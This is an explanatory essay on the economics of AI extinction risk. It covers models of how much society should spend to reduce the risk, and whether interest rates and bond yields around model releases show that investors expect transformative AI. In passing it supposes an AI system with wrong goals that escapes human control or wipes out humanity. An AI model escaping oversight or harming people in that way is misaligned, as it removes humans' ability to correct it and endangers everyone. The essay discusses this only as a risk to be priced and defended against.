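The risk is δ₀ if society spends nothing, and φ is the fraction of it that money can remove. The speed of the fall is k = −T ln(1 − ξ), where T is the number of years before the danger arrives and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. With Jones's other assumptions, the best s solves

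e^(ks) = kφδ₀V(1 − s)².

V is now about 122, because people will be older when the danger arrives and because they discount the future. The last factor reflects how giving up consumption hurts more as less of it remains. In the baseline case, the estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or more than $13,000 per American each year. That would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction.

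The table shows how the answer changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if society spends nothing (δ₀) | 1% | 8.3% of GDP at 0.5% | 23.2% at 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 5.9% at 20% | 20.8% at 80% |
| Fraction of that removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 7.2% at 20% | 12.5% at 80% |
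| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% at $5 million | 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 16.9% at 5 years | 10.2% at 20 years |

The best amount to spend is lower if money works very well, because society needs less of it, and also if money works badly, because most of it is wasted. In the formula, the best amount is zero when effectiveness is so low that kφδ₀V is less than 1. With the other inputs at their baseline values, it reaches zero when spending a full year's GDP would remove only about 15% of the removable risk. It is also zero if δ₀ is 0.1%.

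Effectiveness also explains most of the gap between the rough estimate of 1.8% and the baseline estimate of 15.8%. At the baseline optimum, effectiveness (η) is 0.275, more than 25 times the 0.01 used in the rough calculation. A reader who finds 0.01 plausible has reason to doubt the 15.8%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations in which the best amount was zero fell to 13%.

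These figures all count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the baseline answer to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risk, without giving special weight to the distant future.

But this protection is a public good, so nobody would buy it on their own. Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

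### Paying to remove the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much of its consumption humanity should be willing to give up, every year forever, to eliminate the risk from AI completely. In their main example, the economy grows by 30% a year if AI goes well, and a planner acting for humanity discounts the future at 3% a year. They also assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Their equations then reduce to a simple formula for the share worth giving up to avoid an immediate extinction risk p:

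1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ)).

C₀ is present consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth no more than death, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. For a 10% risk, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. With 5% growth, the share is still 71%. Their figures imply that C₀ is about 47,000, which makes the level at which life is worth no more than death very low. Raising that level to a fiftieth of present consumption would reduce the 87.5% to about 75%. Even when they assume a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of delayed extinction, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption.

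Risk aversion matters far more than any of this. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for 30% growth. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same, which corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk. The limit falls to 0.28% at 1.5, the value they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% at 2. Extra wealth loses its value faster as the coefficient rises, so the planner gains less from the growth.

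These estimates are higher than Jones's, partly because the future at stake is much richer and partly because the payment is assumed to remove the whole risk with certainty. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". That may be true, but willingness to pay to eliminate the risk cannot establish it, because the right amount to spend also depends on how much the available measures would reduce the risk.

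The size of the danger is also open to dispute. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work such as Jones's assumes that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals will harm people. If it might not harm them, δ₀ should be lower, although the risk from people misusing AI would remain.

### From total risk reduction to resilience

Jones's total covers every way of reducing extinction risk from AI, including research on making AI systems safe. Early detection of pathogens and stockpiles of masks would help against a terrorist who used AI to design a virus, but would do little against an AI system that had escaped human control. The model doesn't show how to divide the money between making AI safer and preparing society. It also leaves out harm short of extinction, such as fraud, blackouts or a pandemic that kills millions, which is much of the reason to invest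 in resilience. So the right budget for resilience could be well below Jones's figure or, if the extinction risk is tiny, above it.

The evidence on how well spending works is weak even for ordinary cybersecurity. Willemson's follow-up paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a study of Japanese firms by Tanaka and Matsuura, who found that data on email viruses fitted v^(αz + 1) better than Gordon and Loeb's other family. They compared only those two families, so a third function might have fitted better. Callegaro and colleagues say that public data on cyber losses are too scarce to show how losses vary when attacks cluster. For extinction there is no record to learn from, and Jones's ξ is an assumption.

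Jones also assumes that spending reduces risk immediately, but a vaccine factory takes years to build, and a network of pathogen sensors needs trained staff. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on aligning AI with human goals in 2022. If that field's budget had suddenly grown a hundredfold, most of the extra money would at first have gone to higher salaries. Jones's answer rises to 16.9% of GDP when the danger is only five years away, but that is when slow-growing defences could absorb the least money. Society might do better to spend less in the first year, mostly on training and equipment, and much more later.

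### Reporting a range

With this much uncertainty, a single figure is misleading, but a range can still answer some questions. In the earlier example, a firm has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million. Suppose nobody knows whether the total harm to everyone would be $20 million, $40 million or $80 million, or how much it would cost to halve the chance of a breach. The table gives the best spending in each case, in millions of dollars, using the function S = v/(αz + 1).

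| Cost of halving the chance of a breach | Best for the firm | Best for society if total harm is $20 million | If it is $40 million | If it is $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.31 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The firm spends too little in all nine cases, by about $0.5 million to $9.1 million, so an analyst can be confident that there is a shortfall without knowing its size. The analyst should report both findings, along with the assumption that matters most. Here the shortfall is largest when protection is expensive, because the firm then spends nothing even though some spending would still benefit society. If the cost of protection rose far enough above $5 million, the best amount for society would also fall to zero.

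In Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing extinction risk is probably above 1% of GDP a year, may be far higher, and has about a one-in-three chance of being zero. Those odds depend on the ranges Jones chose, and someone with different views about the danger or the remedies would have reason to change them. Better evidence on the remedies could be especially valuable, because Jones's answer rises from zero to 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of 15%. An early trial that measured how well a defence works could therefore be worth far more than it cost.

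## What interest rates should show if investors expect general AI

Work on defences that are slow to build, such as vaccine factories, has to start before anyone needs them. A company that wants to sell hospitals protection against AI-run attacks in 2030 has to hire engineers well before then. Investors will fund this work in time only if they expect advanced AI and think they can profit from preparing for it. Interest rates offer indirect evidence of what they expect, because if enough investors thought AI would soon transform the economy, they would save and borrow differently, and rates would move.

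Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and developed it later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Economists use "transformative AI" to mean AI that greatly changes growth or human survival. Chow and colleagues apply the term only if "aligned" AI, which acts in line with human values, makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, or if "unaligned" AI wipes out humanity. General AI might do neither, and could raise growth by only a few percentage points if factories, power plants and regulators failed to keep up.

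### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after expected inflation, so it is the reward for postponing consumption. People who expect to be many times richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less. Both groups save less and try to borrow more, which pushes the rate up.

Economists summarise this in a formula known as the Ramsey rule. With extinction and uncertainty written out separately, it is

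r = ρ + θg + δ − ½θ²V.

- r is the yearly real interest rate on a safe loan.
- ρ is time preference, the return people want simply because they would rather have things sooner. A common assumption is 1% a year.
- g is the yearly growth that people expect in their consumption.
- θ is aversion to uneven consumption. If θ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much. (In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the same number measured aversion to risk.)
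- δ is the yearly probability of extinction.
- V is uncertainty about growth, measured as the variance of total growth over the life of the loan, divided by the number of years. People who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution, and this lowers the rate.

If we set ρ to 1% and θ to 1 and ignore the last two terms, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the inflation-linked bond data that Chow and colleagues collected, real rates never went above 5%.

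Precautionary saving can offset much of the rise in interest rates when the expected growth is smaller. Suppose θ is 2, and investors who were confident of 2% annual growth over the next 30 years now expect 4%. That adds 4 percentage points to the 30-year rate. But if the new estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, precautionary saving lowers the rate by 3.75 points. This uncertainty matters more for longer loans, because an error in the yearly growth rate compounds.

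### A bond that pays out in 30 years

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) builds its model around a date after which wealth no longer matters, because either everyone is dead or everyone has all they want. A bond that matures after that date is worthless to its owner in both cases.

Take a government bond that will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real yield of 2% it costs about $55. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that money will be worthless by then, they will pay only 80% as much, or $44, and at that price the yield is about 2.74%. In general, a probability p that money becomes worthless within T years adds

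−ln(1 − p)/T

to the yearly yield on a bond of that length. The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Chance that money is worthless when the bond falls due | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

A moderate chance that AI will make money worthless is hard to detect in 30-year yields, because they can move just as much for other reasons. During 2022 the US 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If the whole rise had been due to AI, it would have implied that investors saw a 45% chance of money becoming worthless within 30 years. Ten-year yields are a better test of whether investors expect this soon, since a 20% chance within the decade would add more than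 two percentage points.

Chow and colleagues also ran a fuller model using a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who researches when transformative AI will arrive. They assumed a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036, and a 15% probability that the AI would be unaligned. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's forecast, which implies a 45% chance of arrival by 2043. A 20% chance by 2043 added 1.1 percentage points, a 10% chance by 2043 added 0.5, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13.

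Raising the probability that the AI would be unaligned from zero to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The effect is small because aligned AI would also make a bond's future payments much less valuable to its buyer. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be nearly 14 times as rich, so with θ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth of what it is worth now, compared with nothing if humanity went extinct.

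Without AI, the model predicted an interest rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points above the actual rate at the time. Chow and colleagues say that this is a known flaw of simple models and that the change in the predicted rate matters more than its level. Still, the error was slightly larger than the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The method can rule out a widespread, confident belief that transformative AI is imminent, but it cannot distinguish a 10% chance from none.

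Most of the harm that resilience addresses falls short of extinction, which makes interest rates harder still to interpret. Survivors of a pandemic or a long blackout would be poorer and need their savings, so people who fear such a disaster save more, which *lowers* the real rate. Suppose θ is 2 and investors see a 10% chance that consumption will be 30% lower than otherwise when a 30-year bond falls due. That risk lowers the bond's yield by about 0.33 percentage points, while a 10% chance of extinction raises it by about 0.35. Investors who saw both risks would accept almost the same yield as investors who saw neither, so low rates do not show that investors are ignoring the disasters that sensors, vaccines and backups are meant to address.

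### Do rates follow expected growth?

Most earlier researchers estimated real interest rates by subtracting expected inflation, which they forecast from past inflation, from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds where they could, because these pay a real return directly. They compared 10-year real rates with professional forecasters' growth expectations from a survey covering 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected GDP growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. In a larger sample, for which they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary yields, the rate was only 0.19 percentage points higher.

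The estimates they trust more, which use changes over time rather than levels, averaged 0.53. All the estimates were positive, which supports the idea that interest rates rise with expected growth. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in rates, and a correlation cannot rule out another cause that moves both.

If real rates rise 0.53 points for each extra point of growth, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise them by about 15 points, which would be obvious. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only 1.6 points. Halperin similarly concedes in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that even 5% growth would be hard to read from interest rates. The 15-point estimate also extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since even China's three decades of rapid growth averaged about 10% a year.

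Most of the evidence on mortality concerns risks to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on dangers that threaten everyone is poor. Chow and colleagues report in their post that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but in their paper they describe mostly the opposite.

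### Long timelines or a mistake

In early 2023, long-term real rates were far lower than they would be if investors expected transformative AI soon. Chow and colleagues suggested that investors may have been right to think it unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or may have badly underestimated its likelihood.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper, calls the one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence arriving within 20 years. This is a poor argument because a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year. The 30-year rate, which the paper puts at 1.6%, is more relevant.

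If investors were wrong about general AI, anyone who knew better could have made a great deal of money. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by about $2 trillion, with roughly half of the loss on bonds with more than ten years to run. They doubted that professional investors would miss such a large opportunity. Investors have also worked out undisclosed information before. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bomb used lithium.

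Low rates could also mean that the formula is wrong. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether a price is right without also testing a theory of what the price should be. A reader who doubts that people would save less before explosive economic growth can accept the data and draw neither conclusion.

Which of these readings is correct matters less for predicting private spending than for judging whether it is adequate. Investors who do not expect transformative AI will not pay for defences against it. That is sensible if the technology is distant, but it leaves society dangerously underprepared if it is near.

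### Traders who never considered the question

The most popular objection in the comments on the post was that Chow and colleagues treat prices as if they contained knowledge that no trader has. On this view, trading firms' internal messages would contain almost no discussion of how AI timelines affect interest rates, so rates could not reflect a judgement about those timelines. Others replied that the arguments were public and the potential profit enormous, so they would be surprised if nobody with money had looked.

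Halperin, who once traded inflation-linked bonds for a hedge fund, adds in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* that a price need not match the average investor's opinion. It depends on the trader who is undecided between buying and selling, and people who have studied a question closely may bet more on it. He mentions the fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects rates to rise. The fund then had about $1.5 billion, but that is less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion of US government bonds that private investors held when the post appeared. Halperin also says the average ten-year growth forecast from banks and consultancies had barely changed.

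The commenters debated Covid-19 as a test case. American share prices began to crash around 20 February 2020. Some recalled that their friends had been worried since January and had discussed stocking up on supplies by early February. Others defended investors, noting that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if that defence is right, investors reacted when the virus was already spreading in several countries. Investors can sell shares with a few weeks' notice, but building a vaccine factory takes longer.

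### Few can profit from a doomsday bet

"Limits to arbitrage" are the obstacles that stop well-informed traders from correcting a wrong price, and they are unusually large for a bet on transformative AI. The obvious trade is to borrow long-term government bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply once rates have risen. But the trader gets nothing if AI kills everyone first, and has little use for the profit if AI makes everyone extremely rich. The trade therefore pays well only if other investors change their minds, pushing rates up, while money still matters.

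The bet could take many years to pay off, and losses could force the trader to close it before then. If the trader shorts bonds whose price falls by about 20% for each percentage point that rates rise, a three-point rise would earn roughly 60% of the amount sold. But if rates fell by a point first, the trader would be down about 20% and might have to close the position. One commenter said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes bets on interest rates that last for years. Halperin concedes that prices are less reliable when a bet takes a long time to pay off, and gives the example of election betting, where hopeless candidates can keep implausible odds for years because it isn't worth tying up money to bet against them.

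Chow and colleagues reply that people who borrow and spend don't need to wait for other investors. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at 0% expects to repay only $5 on average. If enough people borrowed for this reason, rates would rise even if hedge funds did nothing. The reply is sound in principle, but few people can borrow as cheaply as a government, and those who do must repay in full if AI arrives later than they expected.

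Like the trader, a company that builds defences ahead of demand can be right about the danger and still run out of money before its customers agree.

### Are shares a better gauge?

AI companies' shares have drawbacks as a measure of investors' expectations about AI, though critics also ask why anyone would use government bonds instead. Extinction would make shares worthless, so hopes and fears about AI push share prices in opposite directions. Some leading developers were also not publicly traded, and a government might seize the profits of one that succeeded.

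Growth itself may also lower share prices. If a company's dividends D grow as fast as consumption forever, and there is no risk, its shares are worth

D/(r − g) = D/(ρ + (θ − 1)g).

Faster growth increases future dividends but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. When θ is 1, the two effects cancel. Faster growth lowers share prices when θ is above 1 and raises them when θ is below 1. For example, with θ at 2 and ρ at 1%, shares are worth 33 times the dividend if growth is 2%, but only 17 times if growth is 5%. Economists disagree about whether θ is above or below 1.

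The share prices of individual companies give more specific evidence. If chipmakers' shares rise much faster than the rest of the market, investors probably expect large sales of AI hardware. This is evidence about profits from selling AI, but investors could expect those profits without considering AI's dangers.

### New things to buy

The formula assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring new kinds of goods, not just more of the same ones, and the economist Phil Trammell has developed a version of this point. A rich member of Genghis Khan's horde could do little with more money except buy another horse, but a rich person today can buy medicines and flights. If AI leads to treatments that add decades to life, people might save for them, and rates need not rise.

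Halperin regards this objection as one of the best arguments against the thesis, but thinks that people whose incomes grew by 30% a year could probably afford the treatments without having saved for them. A commenter on another forum post, *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, similarly concludes that new goods prevent anyone from inferring investors' beliefs directly from interest rates, but that low rates are still some evidence that most investors don't expect general AI soon. The objection doesn't apply to the extinction half of the argument, because nobody would be alive to buy the new goods.

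### If the gains go to a few

The argument so far assumes that everyone would share in the growth. If only a small elite expects to get rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues answer that the wealthy have more influence on financial markets, so their reluctance to save would dominate, and that 30% growth would have to benefit most people anyway. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much the conclusion about interest rates depends on this answer.

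In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI will take over all human work and that households will control this AI labour according to their wealth when the AI arrives. A household with capital kᵢ receives a share proportional to kᵢ^λ. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

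Households therefore compete to accumulate capital, but because they all do it, none gains on the others, and they all give up consumption for nothing. The extra saving lowers what capital earns in production. Interest rates still rise, because a household that lends its money instead of owning capital gives up part of its claim on future AI labour, so it demands a much higher rate. With λ at 1, one-year real rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. In Maresca's results for λ at 2, the one-year rate is 17.7% and the 30-year rate is 14.1%.

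The second model, from 2026, gives the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Quoted in *AI could send interest rates higher*, from the financial newsletter The Breakdown, Maresca explains that people who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets such as shares put more into safe savings when their income is threatened, and accept lower interest as they compete to lend.

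The growth term in the Ramsey rule is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, buyers who expected their consumption to shrink by half a per cent a year would accept a real rate of zero, however fast the economy as a whole grew. Chow and colleagues' reply about the wealthy therefore works only if the wealthy set the price of bonds, and it fails if they put their money into shares and leave the bonds to worried workers.

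Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is wide enough to weaken any inference that low rates mean investors don't expect general AI. It does less to weaken the inference that they don't expect extinction, because workers and shareholders would die together.

The models also differ on who could afford to prepare. At a 14% real rate, preventing $1 million of harm 20 years from now is worth only about $73,000 today, so both companies and governments would struggle to justify defences that take a long time to build. In the second model, a government could borrow at almost no real cost, but a company raising money from shareholders could not, because the extra return they demand over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. In that case, even investors who fully expected general AI might leave long-term defences to the government.

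## What bond and share prices show so far

Interest rates depend on too many things for their level to show whether investors see a modest chance of general AI. A more promising method is to check whether rates move when investors get new information, such as the release of a stronger model. Researchers who tried this found that bond yields fell around model releases by the leading American developers. In theory, yields would have risen if those releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

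### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds because payments on a safe bond don't depend on any company's profits, so its price changes mostly reflect how much investors value having money in the future.

They added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of these windows overlap, and they used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders often see a model early. For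 example, METR, which tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Bond yields often move by 10 basis points for no obvious reason. In the week to 13 November 2026, the 30-year Treasury yield rose by 22 basis points, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi therefore had to show that their average was unlikely to be due to chance, which they did in two main ways.

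- In the random-date test, a computer picked 30 trading days at random, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. It repeated this 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, fewer than 1% of the random sets produced a movement in the ten-year yield as extreme as the real one.
- The time-shift test keeps the real dates but slides the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for developers rushing out models in response to one another. It needs a long run of data after the last release, so it leaves out models released after early July 2025.

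Anyone who tests many bonds will find a few that look unusual by chance. After a correction for this, the probability of a result this extreme arising by chance was 3.9% in the random-date test and 8% in the time-shift test. With the longer window of 30 trading days on each side, the probabilities were 13% and 15%. There is therefore fairly good evidence that yields fell in the weeks around a release, but weak evidence that the fall lasted.

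To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. One question there asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved closer to the present around 17 of the releases, and yields fell clearly around those. It moved further away around 13 others, where yields showed no significant change. In the shorter window, ranking the releases by change in forecast also gave a fairly similar order to ranking them by change in yield, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. In the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

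The pattern isn't explained by any single event, such as the release of GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields still fell around the 17 encouraging releases whichever three dates Andrews and Farboodi left out, although some omissions made the fall statistically insignificant. Oddly, yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the news was not really bad. Even around those 13, forecasters on another Metaculus question became slightly more confident that human-level AI will exist before 2040.

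### Open models had the opposite effect

The four developers in the main study usually keep their models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields at maturities of ten years and longer fell by roughly 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly 10 around the typical open one. When all releases were pooled, the effect was about zero.

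Open and closed models use similar technology, so this result is hard to explain if yields simply track AI progress. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that companies will borrow to build their own systems around them. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, or between stronger and weaker models. It also didn't matter whether the Metaculus forecast moved closer or further away, although that distinction is central to Andrews and Farboodi's results. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they still found a fall in yields around encouraging releases, but with weaker statistical support. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was also hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. With so few releases, either pattern could change with more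 data.

### Less growth, or a safer government?

In the standard model, a fall in real yields means investors expect slower growth, or think money is less likely to become worthless through extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming risk aversion of 2, or the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

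Both totals are hard to believe. The first would reduce expected growth from 2% to about 0.5%. The second would require investors in 2022 to have put the probability at 2.93% a year or more (at least 26% per decade), and then to have abandoned that view during three years of rapid AI progress. A comparison between two kinds of bond also counts against the second explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would become worthless together, so a change in the probability of that happening should not affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change for longer maturities.

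Andrews and Farboodi accept that their model's assumptions are unrealistic and discuss several other explanations. One is Maresca's account, in which workers who fear for their wages save more. Another is that AI enriches people who are already wealthy and save much of what they gain. Fear of a disaster that most people would survive, such as a pandemic, could also lower yields. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

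Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that yields fall because investors expect *more* growth. Governments repay their debts out of taxes, and growth raises tax revenue much faster than it raises spending. By official US estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, revenue would fall by $572 billion over a decade, but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the reverse effect. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. The debt would be safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

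They estimate that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced in that extra growth, though elsewhere in the same article they give 101. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data, with 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in the three days around a release. Using the 70-point estimate, about 0.01 percentage points of extra yearly growth would be enough to explain that fall. Depending on the model, almost the same evidence can therefore imply a small rise in expected growth or a larger fall.

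Other prices give this account little support. If releases had made the government look safer, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell around encouraging releases, even though a safer government does not by itself make companies safer. AI might have improved the companies' prospects too, which would hide any effect of a safer government. Kung and colleagues add that Congress may give away the extra revenue, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

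### Rates rose anyway

Yields fell around AI releases but rose overall. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses four models to estimate the long-run real rate from the prices of inflation-linked bonds. This is the rate investors expect on short-term loans five to ten years ahead, after any current boom or slump has passed. The paper covers only three days around each release because a longer window picks up more unrelated news.

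Their four estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases. But they rose by 96 to 147 basis points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. News about government budgets, such as the official cost of a tax bill, accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The estimates also fell around meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Most of the increase therefore came on days without any such news, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle.

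AI may still have contributed to the rise in yields. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that investors might learn about AI gradually, from company results and seeing it in use, which a three-day window would miss. But anyone who attributes the rise to expectations of general AI has to explain why yields fell when the most direct news about AI arrived.

Yields then rose much further in 2026. The ten-year yield went from 3.96% on 27 February to 5.31% on 5 October, then fell to 4.85% on 25 November, according to Dow Jones' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026). The 30-year yield was 4.63%, 5.66% and 5.23% on the same dates, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). By early December the ten-year yield had risen to 5.01%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Holds at 5.01% Ahead of the Fed Decision* (2026).

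If the whole rise in yields from February to October came from a new belief that AI might make money worthless, the ten-year yield would imply a 13% chance of this within ten years, and the 30-year yield a 27% chance within 30 years. Some AI researchers would find those odds reasonable, so the size of the rise does not rule out this explanation. But there are several less exotic explanations, and the table shows how each should affect yields.

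| Possible cause | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| War, oil prices and inflation | Ordinary yields rise much more than inflation-linked ones | Partly fits, but inflation-linked yields were also high |
| Government deficits | Both rise, especially after budget news | Explains about a fifth of the rise in the long-run real rate up to September 2025 |
| Borrowing by AI companies | Both rise, and the companies' own yields rise more | Fits the timing, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
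| Faster ordinary growth | Both rise, including after good news about AI | Strong economic data in September 2026, but yields fell around AI releases |
| Expectations of general AI | Both rise after good news about AI | Yields fell around AI releases |

Financial journalists disagreed about why US Treasury yields had risen, even on the same day. On 18 August, in *US 30-year yields hit highest level since 2007*, Banerjee (2026) pointed to stalled talks to end the war between the United States and Iran, and to oil at more than $90 a barrel, while in *The 30-Year Treasury Hits a 19-Year High*, South (2026) blamed four other factors and ruled out inflation. In September, in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, Phillips (2026) linked a further jump to strong economic data and renewed fear of inflation.

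Inflation can't fully explain high bond yields, because yields are also high on inflation-linked bonds, which protect their owners from it. In mid-September the US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.65%, the highest since 2008, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (Yang), *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高*. This yield doesn't imply that investors expect general AI, since the Ramsey rule can give a real interest rate of 3% with ordinary growth of 2%.

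Deficits are a likely contributor. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of US government bonds.

When AI companies sell more long-term bonds, investors demand higher yields to hold the larger supply. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes analysts who blame this borrowing for part of a jump in yields in May. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Pound Sterling Live (2026), counted $489 billion of AI-related debt issued by that point in 2026, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2026) estimated that highly rated AI borrowers could add up to an eighth as much long-term debt to the market in 2026 as the US government would. The effect on yields may be smaller than these figures suggest because, as MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury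 Yields* (2026) notes, investors have begun to treat AI companies' bonds less like government bonds, so the two compete less directly.

This borrowing shows that lenders expect AI companies to earn enough to repay them, but not that they expect general AI, because a bondholder gets only the agreed interest however well the technology does. Deficits, inflation, growth and AI companies' borrowing could plausibly explain the rise in 2026 without any widespread belief that general AI is near, though a modest belief of that kind could also have contributed.

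### Why share prices are ambiguous

Share prices reflect interest rates and attitudes to risk as well as expected profits. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response around the 30 release dates in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use.

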